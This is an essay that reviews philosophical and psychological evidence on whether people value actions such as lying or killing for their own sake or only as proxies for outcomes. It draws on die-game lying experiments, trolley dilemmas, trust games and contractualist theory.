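# Whether people value actions in themselves or only for their outcomes

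## The question and the words it needs

People often refuse to lie, kill or break a promise even when doing so would lead to a better outcome. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about why. Some think people care about certain kinds of action for their own sake. Others think people care only about outcomes, and that a rule such as "don't lie" is a shortcut worth keeping because lies usually do harm. This is a dispute about human psychology, and it is separate from the question of whether lying is wrong.

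A simple laboratory game reduces the dispute to one choice. An experimenter tells one player, the sender, that a die has come up 2. The sender then sends a message naming a number to a second player, the receiver, who has to pick a number from 1 to 6. If the receiver picks 2, both players get $20. If the receiver picks any other number, both get $30. The receiver knows neither the roll nor the payoffs, so a lie that the receiver believes earns each player an extra $10. Economists call a lie that benefits both the liar and the other person a Pareto white lie. Erat and Gneezy, in *White Lies* (2012), found that many senders would not tell one, and concluded that these people were averse to lying regardless of the outcome. Vanberg, who later repeated the experiment, reports in *Who never tells a lie?* (2017) that 35% of Erat and Gneezy's senders told the truth.

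Suppose that one of those truthful senders fully expected the receiver to believe her. Her choice alone doesn't show why she refused to lie. She may dislike lying so much that $10 apiece does not make up for it. Or she may have learned over the years that lies tend to hurt people, and followed that lesson without noticing that this lie hurts nobody.

### Terminal preferences and proxies

A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake, so it remains even when the thing serves no further end. The matching term in philosophy is intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". A proxy is something a person prefers or avoids because it usually goes with an outcome the person cares about. For example, if someone avoids lying only because lies usually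 go with harm, then lying is a proxy for harm.

The other two terms are act type and outcome. An act type is a kind of action, such as lying or killing, defined without reference to its further results. The definition excludes only further results because some act types already include one, as killing includes a death. But people can also die without being killed by anyone, as in a landslide, and someone might mind killing a person more than they mind the death. An outcome is what follows from an action, not including the performance of the action itself.

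A little arithmetic makes the disagreement sharper. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes an idealised decision-maker who rates every possible outcome and then scores each action by the outcomes it is likely to bring:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (utility of the outcome × probability of the outcome, given the action)

The essay's example is a person deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The person wants to give penicillin only because it makes her more likely to survive. If they came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would immediately stop wanting to give it, even though they cared about her just as much.

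Nobody built like this could have a terminal preference against lying, unless one counts the lie itself as part of the outcome. To describe a person who does have one, we can add a term:

value of an action = weight on the act type + expected utility of its outcomes

On the proxy view, the weight is zero for every act type, and a strong feeling against lying is a stored estimate of the second term. On the opposing view, the weight on lying is negative and would stay negative even if every lie were harmless. The weight does not have to be enormous. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that a person who would let the sister die to stop a black hole from swallowing the Earth still wants her to live for her own sake. Similarly, someone who lies to save a life may still have a terminal preference against lying but care more about saving the life.

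### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley, and Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) set out the two versions psychologists now use most. In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen. A passer-by can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, the passer-by stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push the man into its path, which will kill him and save the five.

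Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she asked said it would be wrong to push the man. Larger samples show the same pattern less strongly. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed sacrificing one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and support was higher for the switch in every country. The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are a poor guide to whole populations, though the order of the two cases looks much more reliable.

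Five people live and one dies in both cases, so the number of deaths cannot explain the gap. Awad and colleagues point to two differences. The heavy man's death is the means of saving the five, while the lone workman's death is a side effect, and only the footbridge case requires physical force against someone. The pattern of answers fits both terminal preferences about actions and proxies. Those who believe in terminal preferences can say that shoving a man to his death is a type of act people cannot stand. Those who believe in proxies can say that shoving people off bridges almost always ends badly, and that people react to this usual result even when a story stipulates a better one.

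### Moral theory, judgement and motive

The claims "people reject pushing the man", "people are not consequentialists" and "people value actions in themselves" are about different things, though it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

Consequentialism is a moral theory whose most prominent version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, holds that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Its main rival is deontology. According to the same encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics*, the most familiar deontological theories hold that morality forbids some choices however good their effects. Both theories are about what people ought to do, so a deontologist can believe that everyone has a reason not to kill without making any claim about what people want.

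Moral judgement is what people say is right, and Awad and colleagues measured it by asking what the man in the picture should do. What people say they would do can be quite different. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) cite an earlier study in which, averaged over the two trolley cases, 85% of people said they would act but 65% thought acting was permissible. Jiang and Harvey asked their own participants to guess how many other people would find acting acceptable, and found the opposite gap. These participants rated acting as more acceptable to others than likely for themselves.

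A person's motive is what they actually want, and neither kind of answer reveals it directly. Awad and colleagues found that fewer people endorsed the sacrifice in countries where friends are hard to replace. They suggest that endorsing it makes a person look untrustworthy, which does more harm in those countries. If they are right, some refusals that sound like judgments of an action are partly about an outcome, the speaker's standing with other people.

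So a person's motives can conflict with her moral theory. A convinced consequentialist on the footbridge might calculate that she ought to push and still be unable to make herself do it. In a milder case that Thomson describes, some people who agree that turning the trolley is permissible still feel uncomfortable about it. Their discomfort might come from a terminal preference against killing or from a well-trained proxy, but it clearly does not come from a belief that turning the trolley is forbidden.

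The reverse mismatch also occurs in people who keep strictly to a rule for the sake of its results. *The Unified Theory of Normative Ethics*, an essay that defends the proxy view, starts from the fact that working out the consequences of every action takes too long. It is quicker to remember which kinds of action usually go well and stick to them. Someone who reasons this way may never lie, and may sound exactly like a person who thinks lying is bad in itself.

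Matching behaviour is therefore weak evidence of matching reasons. *Deontology for Consequentialists* gives the analogy that "has kidneys" does not mean "has a spine", even if every creature with one has the other. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay mainly about the design of AI systems, describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, in a cycle. This is foolish if he cares about which pizza he ends up with, but if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting what he wants for very little money. The essay holds that people have preferences both about how things end up and about what happens along the way.

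### Four tests

To find out which sort of preference someone has, one has to change the situation and see what the preference does.

The most direct way to test whether someone values an action in itself is to remove its result. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a person has pocketed the car keys to go and buy chocolate, hears that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop, and takes the keys out again. The person wanted the keys only as a means of getting chocolate. In the laboratory version, called a devaluation test, psychologists remove the value of an action's result and see whether the agent still performs or avoids the action. Thought experiments can do the same for cases that no laboratory could stage. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, notes that people can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably occur together, and suggests imagining one without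 the other, for example by asking whether it matters if a rare rodent species that affects nothing else survives. If our sender still hates lying once she is certain that no harm can follow, that is some evidence of a terminal preference. The test's weakness is that reactions can outlast their purpose. *The Unified Theory of Normative Ethics* gives the example of entrenched traditions, which people still treat as good after the circumstances that made them useful have gone. A single person's learned action values might persist in the same way.

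A cost test measures whether people will give something up to keep to the act when the results are equal or worse. Truthful senders in the die game seem to give up $10 of their own and $10 of the receiver's, but most of those in Vanberg's later version did not expect to lose anything. Vanberg ran the game again, in euros, with 106 senders at the University of Heidelberg, and asked them what they expected the receiver to do. Of the 32 senders (30%) who told the truth, 24 said that the receiver would pick a different number from the one in the message. They expected the truth to mislead the receiver and earn both players €30. Vanberg concluded that between 6% and 16% of senders behaved as people with a pure aversion to lying would.

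Vanberg then changed the game so that senders could be confident of being believed. Both players now knew that they would always earn the same amount, and they played repeated rounds as a team. In the 72 rounds where a wrong guess paid better, every message was a lie. However, a lie to a teammate who will be glad of it is unusual, and other experiments have had different results. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2021) lists thirteen studies of such lies, ten of which found at least some reluctance to tell them. Vanberg's questionnaire does show that participants may not see a cost that the experimenter assumes is there.

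Experimenters can also keep the result the same and vary how good or bad the person expects it to be. A preference for a proxy should change with those expectations, as the wish to give penicillin does, while a terminal preference should not. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* quote a strict version of this requirement from Gawronski and colleagues, that nobody should label a judgement consequentialist without first confirming that it is sensitive to consequences. The results of this test are hard to interpret because experimenters see choices, and a choice can change while the preference behind it stays the same, as with the person who gives up the sister to save the Earth. Unchanged answers can mislead too. Jiang and Harvey found that people were about equally willing to sacrifice one person for five whether the train would kill whoever it hit or only injure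 them. This could mean that they were responding to the act and ignoring the stakes, but someone who cared only about minimising total harm would also have given the same answer both times, because the stakes fell for all six people.

Finally, one can ask whether the person keeps the preference after learning all the relevant facts and thinking it over. *The Unified Theory of Normative Ethics* relies on this test. It claims that preferences about actions lose whenever they conflict with preferences about outcomes, and that people keep a norm such as the one against murder because they agree that it is a good heuristic. If someone kept a preference about actions while fully aware that it served no purpose, the proxy view would have trouble explaining it. But reflection doesn't reliably show what people want. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, though it takes the distinction between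 means and ends very seriously, concedes that people do not know their own values and can find out only through error-prone investigation. Someone who has just accepted a moral theory may also report the preferences that the theory recommends. And a preference about actions could lose every conflict simply because it is weak.

The tests can disagree. Suppose a man brought up never to lie tells the truth even when a lie would be harmless, gives up money to do so, and still refuses to lie when the sum increases. After a week's reflection, he decides that this is a silly habit he would be glad to lose. He has a terminal preference for honesty by the first three tests, but not by the reflection test. His sister endorses honesty for its own sake after long thought, but lies whenever enough is at stake. She passes the reflection test but seems to fail the sensitivity test.

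Part of the dispute is over which of these results defines the word "terminal". A short reference page, *Terminal vs instrumental*, calls a preference terminal when a person derives it "locally", without looking at further consequences, which would make the man's honesty terminal. But its example is someone who enjoys chocolate and also approves of enjoying it, and the man does not approve of his honesty. A defender of the proxy view can call his honesty a leftover heuristic, while an opponent can call it a terminal preference that he wishes he didn't have. The two could agree about everything he will ever do and still disagree about whether the preference is terminal, because saying that a terminal preference remains when the thing serves no further end doesn't specify how long it must remain or whether the person must want it to.

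## The view that rules about actions stand in for outcomes

People who think that "don't lie" stands in for an outcome have to say which outcome. Lies can hurt whoever believes them, but they can also damage the liar's reputation or ruin an arrangement that suited everybody. The choice matters because someone who cares about the rule only for the sake of an outcome should stop caring about it when they see that a lie won't affect that outcome, and different lies affect different outcomes. If a woman lies to help a stranger and her neighbours find out, she may have ruined her reputation even though she harmed nobody else.

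### Welfare

In the oldest version of this view, rules stand in for the wellbeing of everyone an action affects. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick examined the rules of ordinary morality and found most of them imprecise. When people had to decide on an exception, or when two rules clashed, they tended to consider the effects on happiness. For instance, nearly everyone believes in telling the truth, but most people would lie to a sick person if they thought the truth might cause a dangerous shock. Sidgwick concluded that common-sense morality is roughly the code that a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, would recommend to ordinary people. He thought that morality had drifted towards usefulness as it developed, without anyone working the code out this way, so the fit between the rules and happiness is weak evidence of what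 people have in mind when they obey them.

R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that each person thinks about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they learned growing up and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they work out from the consequences which rules are worth having. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who could decide every case at the critical level and would not need rules. Human beings need them because they lack the time and information to do this, and because they cheat in their own favour. The psychologist Jonathan Baron takes up Hare's worry about cheating in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994). His example is someone who believes that most extramarital affairs are not for the best and is deciding whether the one they are considering is an exception.

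For people like this, following a rule can produce better results than calculating. Suppose a man has 100 opportunities to lie. In 10 of them the lie would do good, in the other 90 it would do harm, and the good and the harm are always the same size. He predicts the result correctly 80% of the time. If he lies whenever a lie looks beneficial, he will tell 8 of the 10 good lies and 18 of the 90 harmful ones. He would have done better never to lie at all, even though he is right four times out of five. In general, trusting his own judgement beats the rule only if

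accuracy × share of good lies × benefit > (1 − accuracy) × share of harmful lies × harm

With these numbers, he would need to be right more than 90% of the time. The example also assumes that his mistakes are random. If he makes most of them when he stands to gain, he needs the rule even more.

The man could also reach the rule against lying by calculating, if he took into account how often he misjudges lies. Only 8 of the 26 lies that look beneficial to him are, so a lie that looks beneficial probably isn't. This is why defenders of the proxy view see no conflict between caring about outcomes and refusing to weigh them case by case.

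Rules also save effort, which Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, put into mathematical form. A complete evaluation of an action would trace its effects on every being it touches through all later time:

value of a course of action = sum over all later times t of γ^t × (total welfare at time t)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less. Nobody can compute this sum, so people lump others into groups and consider only the next few steps. Kanwal and colleagues define the "regret" of a strategy as how much worse it does than the full calculation, and they treat each ethical theory as a strategy that is efficient for certain kinds of problem. This explains why someone who cared about welfare would adopt rules, but it isn't evidence that people care only about welfare, because the framework starts from a welfare target and measures every strategy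 against it.

Baron's evidence comes from cases where useful rules go wrong. He compares such rules to the formula for the area of a parallelogram. Students who learn "base times height" without knowing why it works will apply it to shapes it doesn't fit, and fail to apply it to a long parallelogram lying on its side. He suggests that moral rules begin in a similar way. For example, a boy beats up his little brother, and a parent tells him not to hurt people. The parent makes up the rule quickly, and it suits the case, but the boy may grow up to apply it to compulsory vaccination or a fuel tax, where harm to a few people prevents greater harm to others.

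Baron and Ritov asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine with a death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit in this reluctant group was only about 5. Some explained that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but less responsible for a death from the flu. In a later experiment, the preference for inaction largely disappeared after participants heard a Golden Rule argument, which asks what the person at risk would want others to do.

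The proxy view predicts that last result. The chances of death stayed the same, but people gave up the rule once they saw the decision from the child's point of view. Other results fit the view less well. Baron and a colleague asked people about a 100% tax on petrol to slow global warming. Only 39% would vote for it, but 48% of those who would vote against it thought that it would do more good than harm. Of these people, 85% objected that the tax was unfair, 75% that it would harm some people and 35% that it took away a choice people should have. They had compared the outcomes and would still vote for the one they thought worse. In the experiments that Baron reviews, people often saw both versions of a case side by side, so they could notice the conflict, and still defended treating them differently.

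Baron considers the possibility that people have a goal of not doing harm by their own actions, apart from any moral belief. If they did, a rule against harmful acts would help them get what they want, and following it would be consistent with consequentialism. He calls this assumption dubious and sets it aside. That may be reasonable for his purpose, which is to say which decisions are mistakes, but whether people have such a goal is the question in dispute here. He also acknowledges that his account of how people acquire these rules still needs direct evidence.

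The legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended this approach in *Moral Heuristics* (2005). A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works, and Sunstein argued that many moral rules are heuristics that misfire in unusual cases. He described a study in which most people rejected the air bag that gave them the better overall chance of surviving a crash, because it carried a tiny risk of killing them itself. It seems that people hate betrayal by a safety device so much that they will accept a higher risk of death to avoid it. "Punish betrayal" is a sensible rule for dealing with friends, but it misfires with air bags, which are unaffected by how people feel about them.

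DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, objects that these supposed mistakes are too large and too systematic to be by-products of a shortcut, and that people don't make them about welfare or safety in general. In one experiment he cites, participants were more willing to kill a brother to save five brothers than to kill a stranger to save five strangers. A crude rule of kindness should protect a brother at least as firmly as a stranger, so DeScioli concludes that kindness doesn't explain the refusal to kill. A defender of the welfare view could reply that five brothers also matter more to the participant than five strangers do, so there is a stronger reason to break the rule to save them. His other evidence is harder to answer. People condemn some acts that they say cause little or no harm, and they choose harmful inaction over harmful action more often when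 someone might punish them. The second finding suggests that rules about actions serve partly to help people avoid blame.

### Taking sides

DeScioli's alternative goes back to *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013), which starts from the position of bystanders to a quarrel. Two people in a village are fighting, and both ask their neighbours for support. If everyone backs their own friends and relatives, the sides may be evenly matched and the fight will grow. If everyone backs the stronger party, the fight will be short, but the strong will learn that they can do as they like. The neighbours can avoid both problems by siding against whichever of the two did something wrong. As long as they have the same rules, they will all take the same side in each fight, without always supporting the same people.

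On this account, a rule against lying serves to keep bystanders on the same side, and honest people avoid having the whole village against them. Any effect on welfare is incidental. DeScioli points out that when two people fight over food, neighbours could coordinate equally well on a rule against stealing or a rule against refusing to share, although the two rules would often condemn opposite parties. The theory is therefore consistent with people having condemned birth control, lending at interest and scientific inquiry, which are errors on the welfare view.

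This flexibility is also a weakness. If any shared rule would do, it is puzzling that rules against killing and lying are so widespread. Perhaps rules that protect people are easier to agree on, but then the explanation depends on welfare again. DeScioli's case also rests largely on the theory's fit with existing findings. The theory mainly explains condemnation, so to explain why someone refuses to lie when nobody will ever know, it has to add that conscience is a fear of condemnation that persists even in private.

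### Trust

People benefit from impressing not only bystanders but also potential friends and business partners, who want to know whether they will keep a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people who refuse to sacrifice others are trusted more.

The American participants read the footbridge case and then saw another person's answer to it. That person either refused to push the man, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences", or chose to push him, because five lives are better than one. The participants then played a trust game, in which a player can send money to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending money makes a profit if the partner is honest but loses money if the partner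 is selfish, so the amount sent is a fair measure of trust.

With imaginary money, participants sent 63% of their stake to the partner who refused to push and 40% to the partner who would push. When another group played for real money and each participant met only one kind of partner, the figures were 59% and 40%. Everett and colleagues then changed the dilemma:

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to the partner who rejected the killing | Sent to the partner who accepted it |
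|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor: a switch drops the man onto the track | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch: the trolley turns towards one workman | 122 | 53% | 59% (no reliable difference) |
| A trapped soldier begs his leader not to leave him to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The trapdoor result suggests that a distaste for physical violence is not the whole explanation. In the switch case, where the one death is a side effect, refusing to sacrifice the one person earned no extra trust. A larger experiment with 740 people confirmed the contrast. When choosing a partner, 70% of those who had read the footbridge case preferred the person who refused to push, and 64% of those who had read the switch case preferred the person who would turn the trolley.

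FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* as successfully replicated in 2017. But in a larger study with 930 participants, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) found that people mostly trusted whoever shared their opinion. Most participants favoured venting gas from a hospital ward into a room with one soldier in it, and on average participants put more trust in partners who also favoured it. Bostyn and colleagues found the same preference for shared opinions in their pilot data on the footbridge dilemma. Everett and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it, because participants who would push the man themselves usually showed no preference for a partner who would. Refusing to sacrifice someone probably does earn more trust in some dilemmas,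 but this depends a good deal on what the audience thinks.

The audience may also misjudge who is trustworthy. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports that people who refused the trapdoor sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted it, but were no more trustworthy when handling someone else's money. People also look for qualities other than trustworthiness. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people see those who refuse the sacrifice as warm and those who accept it as competent. A surgeon, for example, might reasonably prefer to be seen as competent.

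Treating reputation as the outcome that a rule stands in for has a more basic difficulty. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a published conversation, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains to Crockett why consequentialists seem risky: "under some circumstances, I might decide to break the rule". A man who keeps promises only for his reputation is risky in the same way, since he will break one when nobody is looking. People want a partner who doesn't recalculate whether each promise is worth keeping. So if trust is valuable enough, the best way to get it may be to dislike breaking promises, even in secret. Reputation would then explain why people value keeping promises for its own sake, rather than show that they don't.

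### Agreement

The trapped soldier case left it unclear whether participants cared about the soldier's suffering or his wishes, so Everett and colleagues wrote a new version. In it, the soldier either begs his leader to kill him or begs him not to, and in both cases the enemy will torture him to death if he is left alive. When he asked to die, 88% of participants said that killing him was right, compared with 44% when he asked to live. The soldier's wishes therefore made a large difference, which neither a simple ban on killing nor a simple wish to reduce pain can explain.

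In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose contractualism, the view that morality consists of what people would agree to, as a general theory of how people think about morality. Ideally, everyone with an interest in a decision would bargain over it together. This is too slow, so people take shortcuts. They agree on a standard once and reuse it, such as a rule against lying, or they imagine how the negotiation would go. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes one way to imagine it, which is to ask "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" If the imagined results are bad, people judge the act wrong.

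Levine and colleagues show with a small example that agreement and total welfare can recommend different things. Two people have to divide 10 tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all 10 to the second person produces the most money, $20, but the first person would get nothing and has no reason to accept. A standard result in bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution, says that rational bargainers will choose the division with the largest product of gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is

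x × 2(10 − x)

which is largest when x = 5. The first person gets $5 and the second $10. The total is only $15, but most people would probably call it the fairer split. If everyday rules about sharing and taking are proxies for agreement, they should favour the equal split, and if they are proxies for total welfare they should not.

The theory also explains why people make exceptions. Levine and colleagues describe breaking or revising a rule as renegotiating it, which people do when circumstances change or when they find an arrangement that suits everyone better. This fits the behavior of teammates in Vanberg's die game, who both gained from a false message and lied every time it paid. Welfare could also explain the lying, though, since both players ended up richer.

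It is debatable whether this is an outcome view at all, because the fact that two people would have agreed to an action is not a result of the action. Levine and colleagues can answer that agreements matter because they leave each party better off, which is an outcome. But they concede in a footnote that people with little or no bargaining power still seem to be owed basic rights, and the answer doesn't work for those people. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd similarly objects that people make moral judgements about animals and generations not yet born, neither of whom can bargain.

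*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) adds a criticism of the idea that people use rules to save effort. It argues that limits on computing power alone don't explain when people keep making "model-free" decisions, which rely on how well an action has gone before without any understanding of why. If people still follow such a rule when they have plenty of time to think, the rule does more than save effort. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues use the criticisms to revise the theory and clarify its limits. They have also applied the theory to machines in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), but a proposal about how AI systems should reason isn't evidence of how people do.

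### Utility and expected utility

All these accounts fit the idealised decision-maker that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. In his account, only outcomes have utility, while actions have expected utility. He insists that the two are different types of thing even though both are numbers, like wind speed and temperature.

Yudkowsky uses the distinction against a philosopher who claims that people are always selfish. When a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher says that she must have attached great importance to that decision. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses the two types of value. She rated the action highly, or she wouldn't have done it, but she did so because she cared about her son being alive. The same mistake is easy to make about honesty. If a woman tells the truth when it harms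 her interests, she rated telling it above lying, but she may have done so only because of its results.

On this view, a rule such as "don't lie" stores the result of an earlier judgment about which actions lead to good outcomes. People who treat the rule this way would readily drop it if they learned that lying would lead to a better outcome.

The formalism makes the proxy view precise, but it can't show that the view is true of people. It also leaves open whether the lie itself counts as part of the outcome. Yudkowsky admits that human brains don't clearly distinguish the two types. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief, and it takes effort to work out that one depends on the other. This is awkward for the proxy view, because people who can't feel which of their values are saved calculations may not notice when one has stopped being useful.

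Yudkowsky defended the outcome view again in September 2021, in a long written debate with another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, about what sort of goals advanced AI systems would have. Ngo suggested that something like deontology might be natural for minds. Yudkowsky replied that a short goal can replace a rule book too big for anyone to manage. For example, a doctor with the goal of keeping a patient alive can respond to emergencies that no list of approved treatments covers. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, added that those who follow rules are easier to trust.

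The debate was about machines, and Yudkowsky's argument applies only partly to people. It is a good argument against the idea that anyone acts entirely from rules. A person who plans a journey is pursuing an outcome, and nobody could write down in advance every move the journey might require. But the rules that matter here are few and short. "Don't lie" leaves most of life to other considerations, so a person can easily hold it alongside any number of goals. Natural selection also didn't give people a single short goal that would have covered everything. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that a creature that wanted only to spread its genes would still eat, because it could work out that it needed to. People instead enjoy food for itself, and most of them never think about their genes while eating. If evolution gave people a separate liking for food, it could have given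 them a separate dislike of killing.

Tallinn's point carries over to people better, because people have to decide whom to trust, and the footbridge experiments show that they treat rule-following as a sign of trustworthiness. But it has the same consequence as Kahneman's remark. If people trust rule-followers because rule-followers keep to the rule even when they would gain by breaking it, that trust depends on rule-followers having some motive besides gain.

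### Where a preference comes from and what it is for now

The main objection to the proxy view is that it confuses why people came to dislike lying with what a person who dislikes lying wants. Parents love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but they don't love their children as a means of leaving descendants. Adoptive parents, for example, love children who don't carry their genes. Similarly, a dislike of killing could exist because it once brought people allies, and still be a dislike only of killing itself.

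The objection is strongest against the evolutionary accounts. Everett and colleagues say they are explaining moral intuitions at the "ultimate" level, which is biologists' term for why a trait spread. They don't claim that anyone refuses to push the man in order to seem trustworthy, which would be an explanation at the "proximate" level, or how the trait works inside an individual. DeScioli and Kurzban likewise describe what moral judgement evolved to do. Both accounts could be entirely right about why moral judgement evolved even if everyone alive has a terminal preference against killing.

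This objection applies less to Levine and colleagues, because they set evolutionary explanations aside and make a claim about how people think. If they are right, we should expect people to revise a rule when they discover that everyone concerned would prefer to revise it. Baron also makes a psychological claim, but he concedes more than he may seem to when he writes that "Commitment to such rules is detached from their original purposes." If that is true, a voter who opposes a tax he believes to be beneficial is now committed to a rule that he once used as a shortcut to welfare.

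Defenders of the proxy view can reasonably reply that what a preference is for depends on what would make the person give it up, however it arose. The participants who stopped favouring inaction after hearing the Golden Rule argument had apparently cared about the child all along, and the rule had kept them from acting on that concern. Many people in Baron's experiments never showed the biases. The reply is strongest for rules that people learned for reasons they can still recognise, and Joshua Greene has used a related argument to cast doubt on moral intuitions that people can't justify. Maier and colleagues have tested whether people rely less on rules after seeing them lead to bad results, which is another way to find out whether their commitment to the rules still depends on outcomes.

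The history of a rule is useful because it suggests which outcome to remove when testing whether the rule stands in for that outcome. If lying stands in for harm, people's dislike of it should fade when a lie is harmless. If it stands in for a bad reputation or angry neighbours, the dislike should fade when nobody can find out, and if it stands in for a broken agreement, it should fade when everyone concerned would consent. Someone who still hates to tell a harmless, secret lie that its hearer would welcome can't be trying to avoid any of these outcomes.

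## The view that people value actions in themselves

Philosophers who believe that some acts are wrong in themselves have described in detail how someone who holds this belief thinks. Most were writing about what people ought to do, but some also claimed to describe ordinary people, and psychologists have since tested parts of the description.

### Duties, constraints and the past

W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties with no single principle behind them all. His list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, helping others and not harming them. Because helping is on the list, consequences matter a good deal in his theory. On his view, someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise if that is the only way to help the victims of an accident. But Ross also imagined a case in which keeping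 a promise would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other effects equal. He didn't think people would consider one extra unit a good enough reason to break the promise.

Someone who would break a promise to help accident victims, but not to produce one extra unit of good, attaches a negative weight to breaking promises that falls between those two amounts of good. A defender of the proxy view could say that people turn down the extra unit because broken promises destroy trust. Ross tried to rule this out by stipulating that the other effects are equal, though readers may find it hard to take that stipulation seriously.

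Ross added that an ordinary man usually keeps a promise because he made it, without thinking about the consequences. The blogger Alicorn similarly writes in *Deontology for Consequentialists* that, unlike consequentialists, deontologists judge an act by facts about the act itself or about what came before it. Those facts include what the agent intends, whether she swore an oath, and whether the other person has a right to the truth.

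Alicorn imagines a consequentialist who hears "lying is wrong" and takes it to mean "I want the people around me to have accurate beliefs." Someone with that goal would have to lie to a listener who always believed the opposite of what he was told. A person who tells the truth because she swore to be honest would not lie to him, and she might not care whether anyone would believe the lie. Her reason could easily become a consequentialist one, though. If she keeps her oath only because breaking it would make her miserable, she is avoiding a consequence. One can tell the two kinds of reason apart by asking whether the fact the reason refers to comes before or after the act.

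In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a stricter attitude than Ross's. A person who cares about rights could make it a goal that people violate them as rarely as possible. Nozick thought that rights work differently, as limits on how anyone may pursue any goal, and he called these limits side constraints. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, explains that a side constraint has priority over the greater good and isn't just one more consideration to weigh against it. Someone who thinks this way chooses in two steps:

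1. Rule out every action that breaks a constraint.
2. Choose the action with the best expected outcome from those that are left.

For example, a woman raising money for famine relief might pick whichever method brings in the most, but never consider theft, however much she could steal. She needn't aim to make theft rare, and she might refuse to steal even to prevent several other thefts. Many philosophers find this refusal puzzling. Nozick left open whether people may violate such a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

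Ross's promise-keeper would break a promise if doing so brought about enough good, while a person with a strict constraint wouldn't violate it for any amount of good. Neither description fits the trolley cases in a simple way. Most people accept turning the trolley even though it kills a man, so if they have a constraint against killing, it doesn't cover every killing. Kamm thinks the trolley problem therefore challenges people who believe in side constraints to say which ways of killing the constraint forbids.

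### What people respond to in a dilemma

Psychologists approached the same problem by changing one feature of a story at a time. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people think harm is worse when someone causes it than when someone allows it, worse as a means than as a side effect, and worse when it involves touching the victim. Four of their stories concern a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless something stops or diverts it:

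| Story | Caused or allowed | Means or side effect | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank pushes a man off a footbridge to slow the boxcar | Caused | Means | Yes |
| Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge | Caused | Means | No |
| Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would stop the man from falling | Allowed | Means | No |
| Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar but also drops a man in front of it | Caused | Side effect | No |

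In every story, one man dies and five people live. Evan's story differs from each of the others in one respect. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), the 332 participants rated Evan's action 0.70 points lower than Jeff's inaction and 0.50 points lower than Dennis's action. They rated Frank's push 1.07 points lower than Evan's use of the lever.

Cushman and colleagues compared 18 pairs of stories, and in 17 of them the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction. In 15 pairs the average gap was less than one point. Such small differences look more like Ross's weights than like absolute prohibitions.

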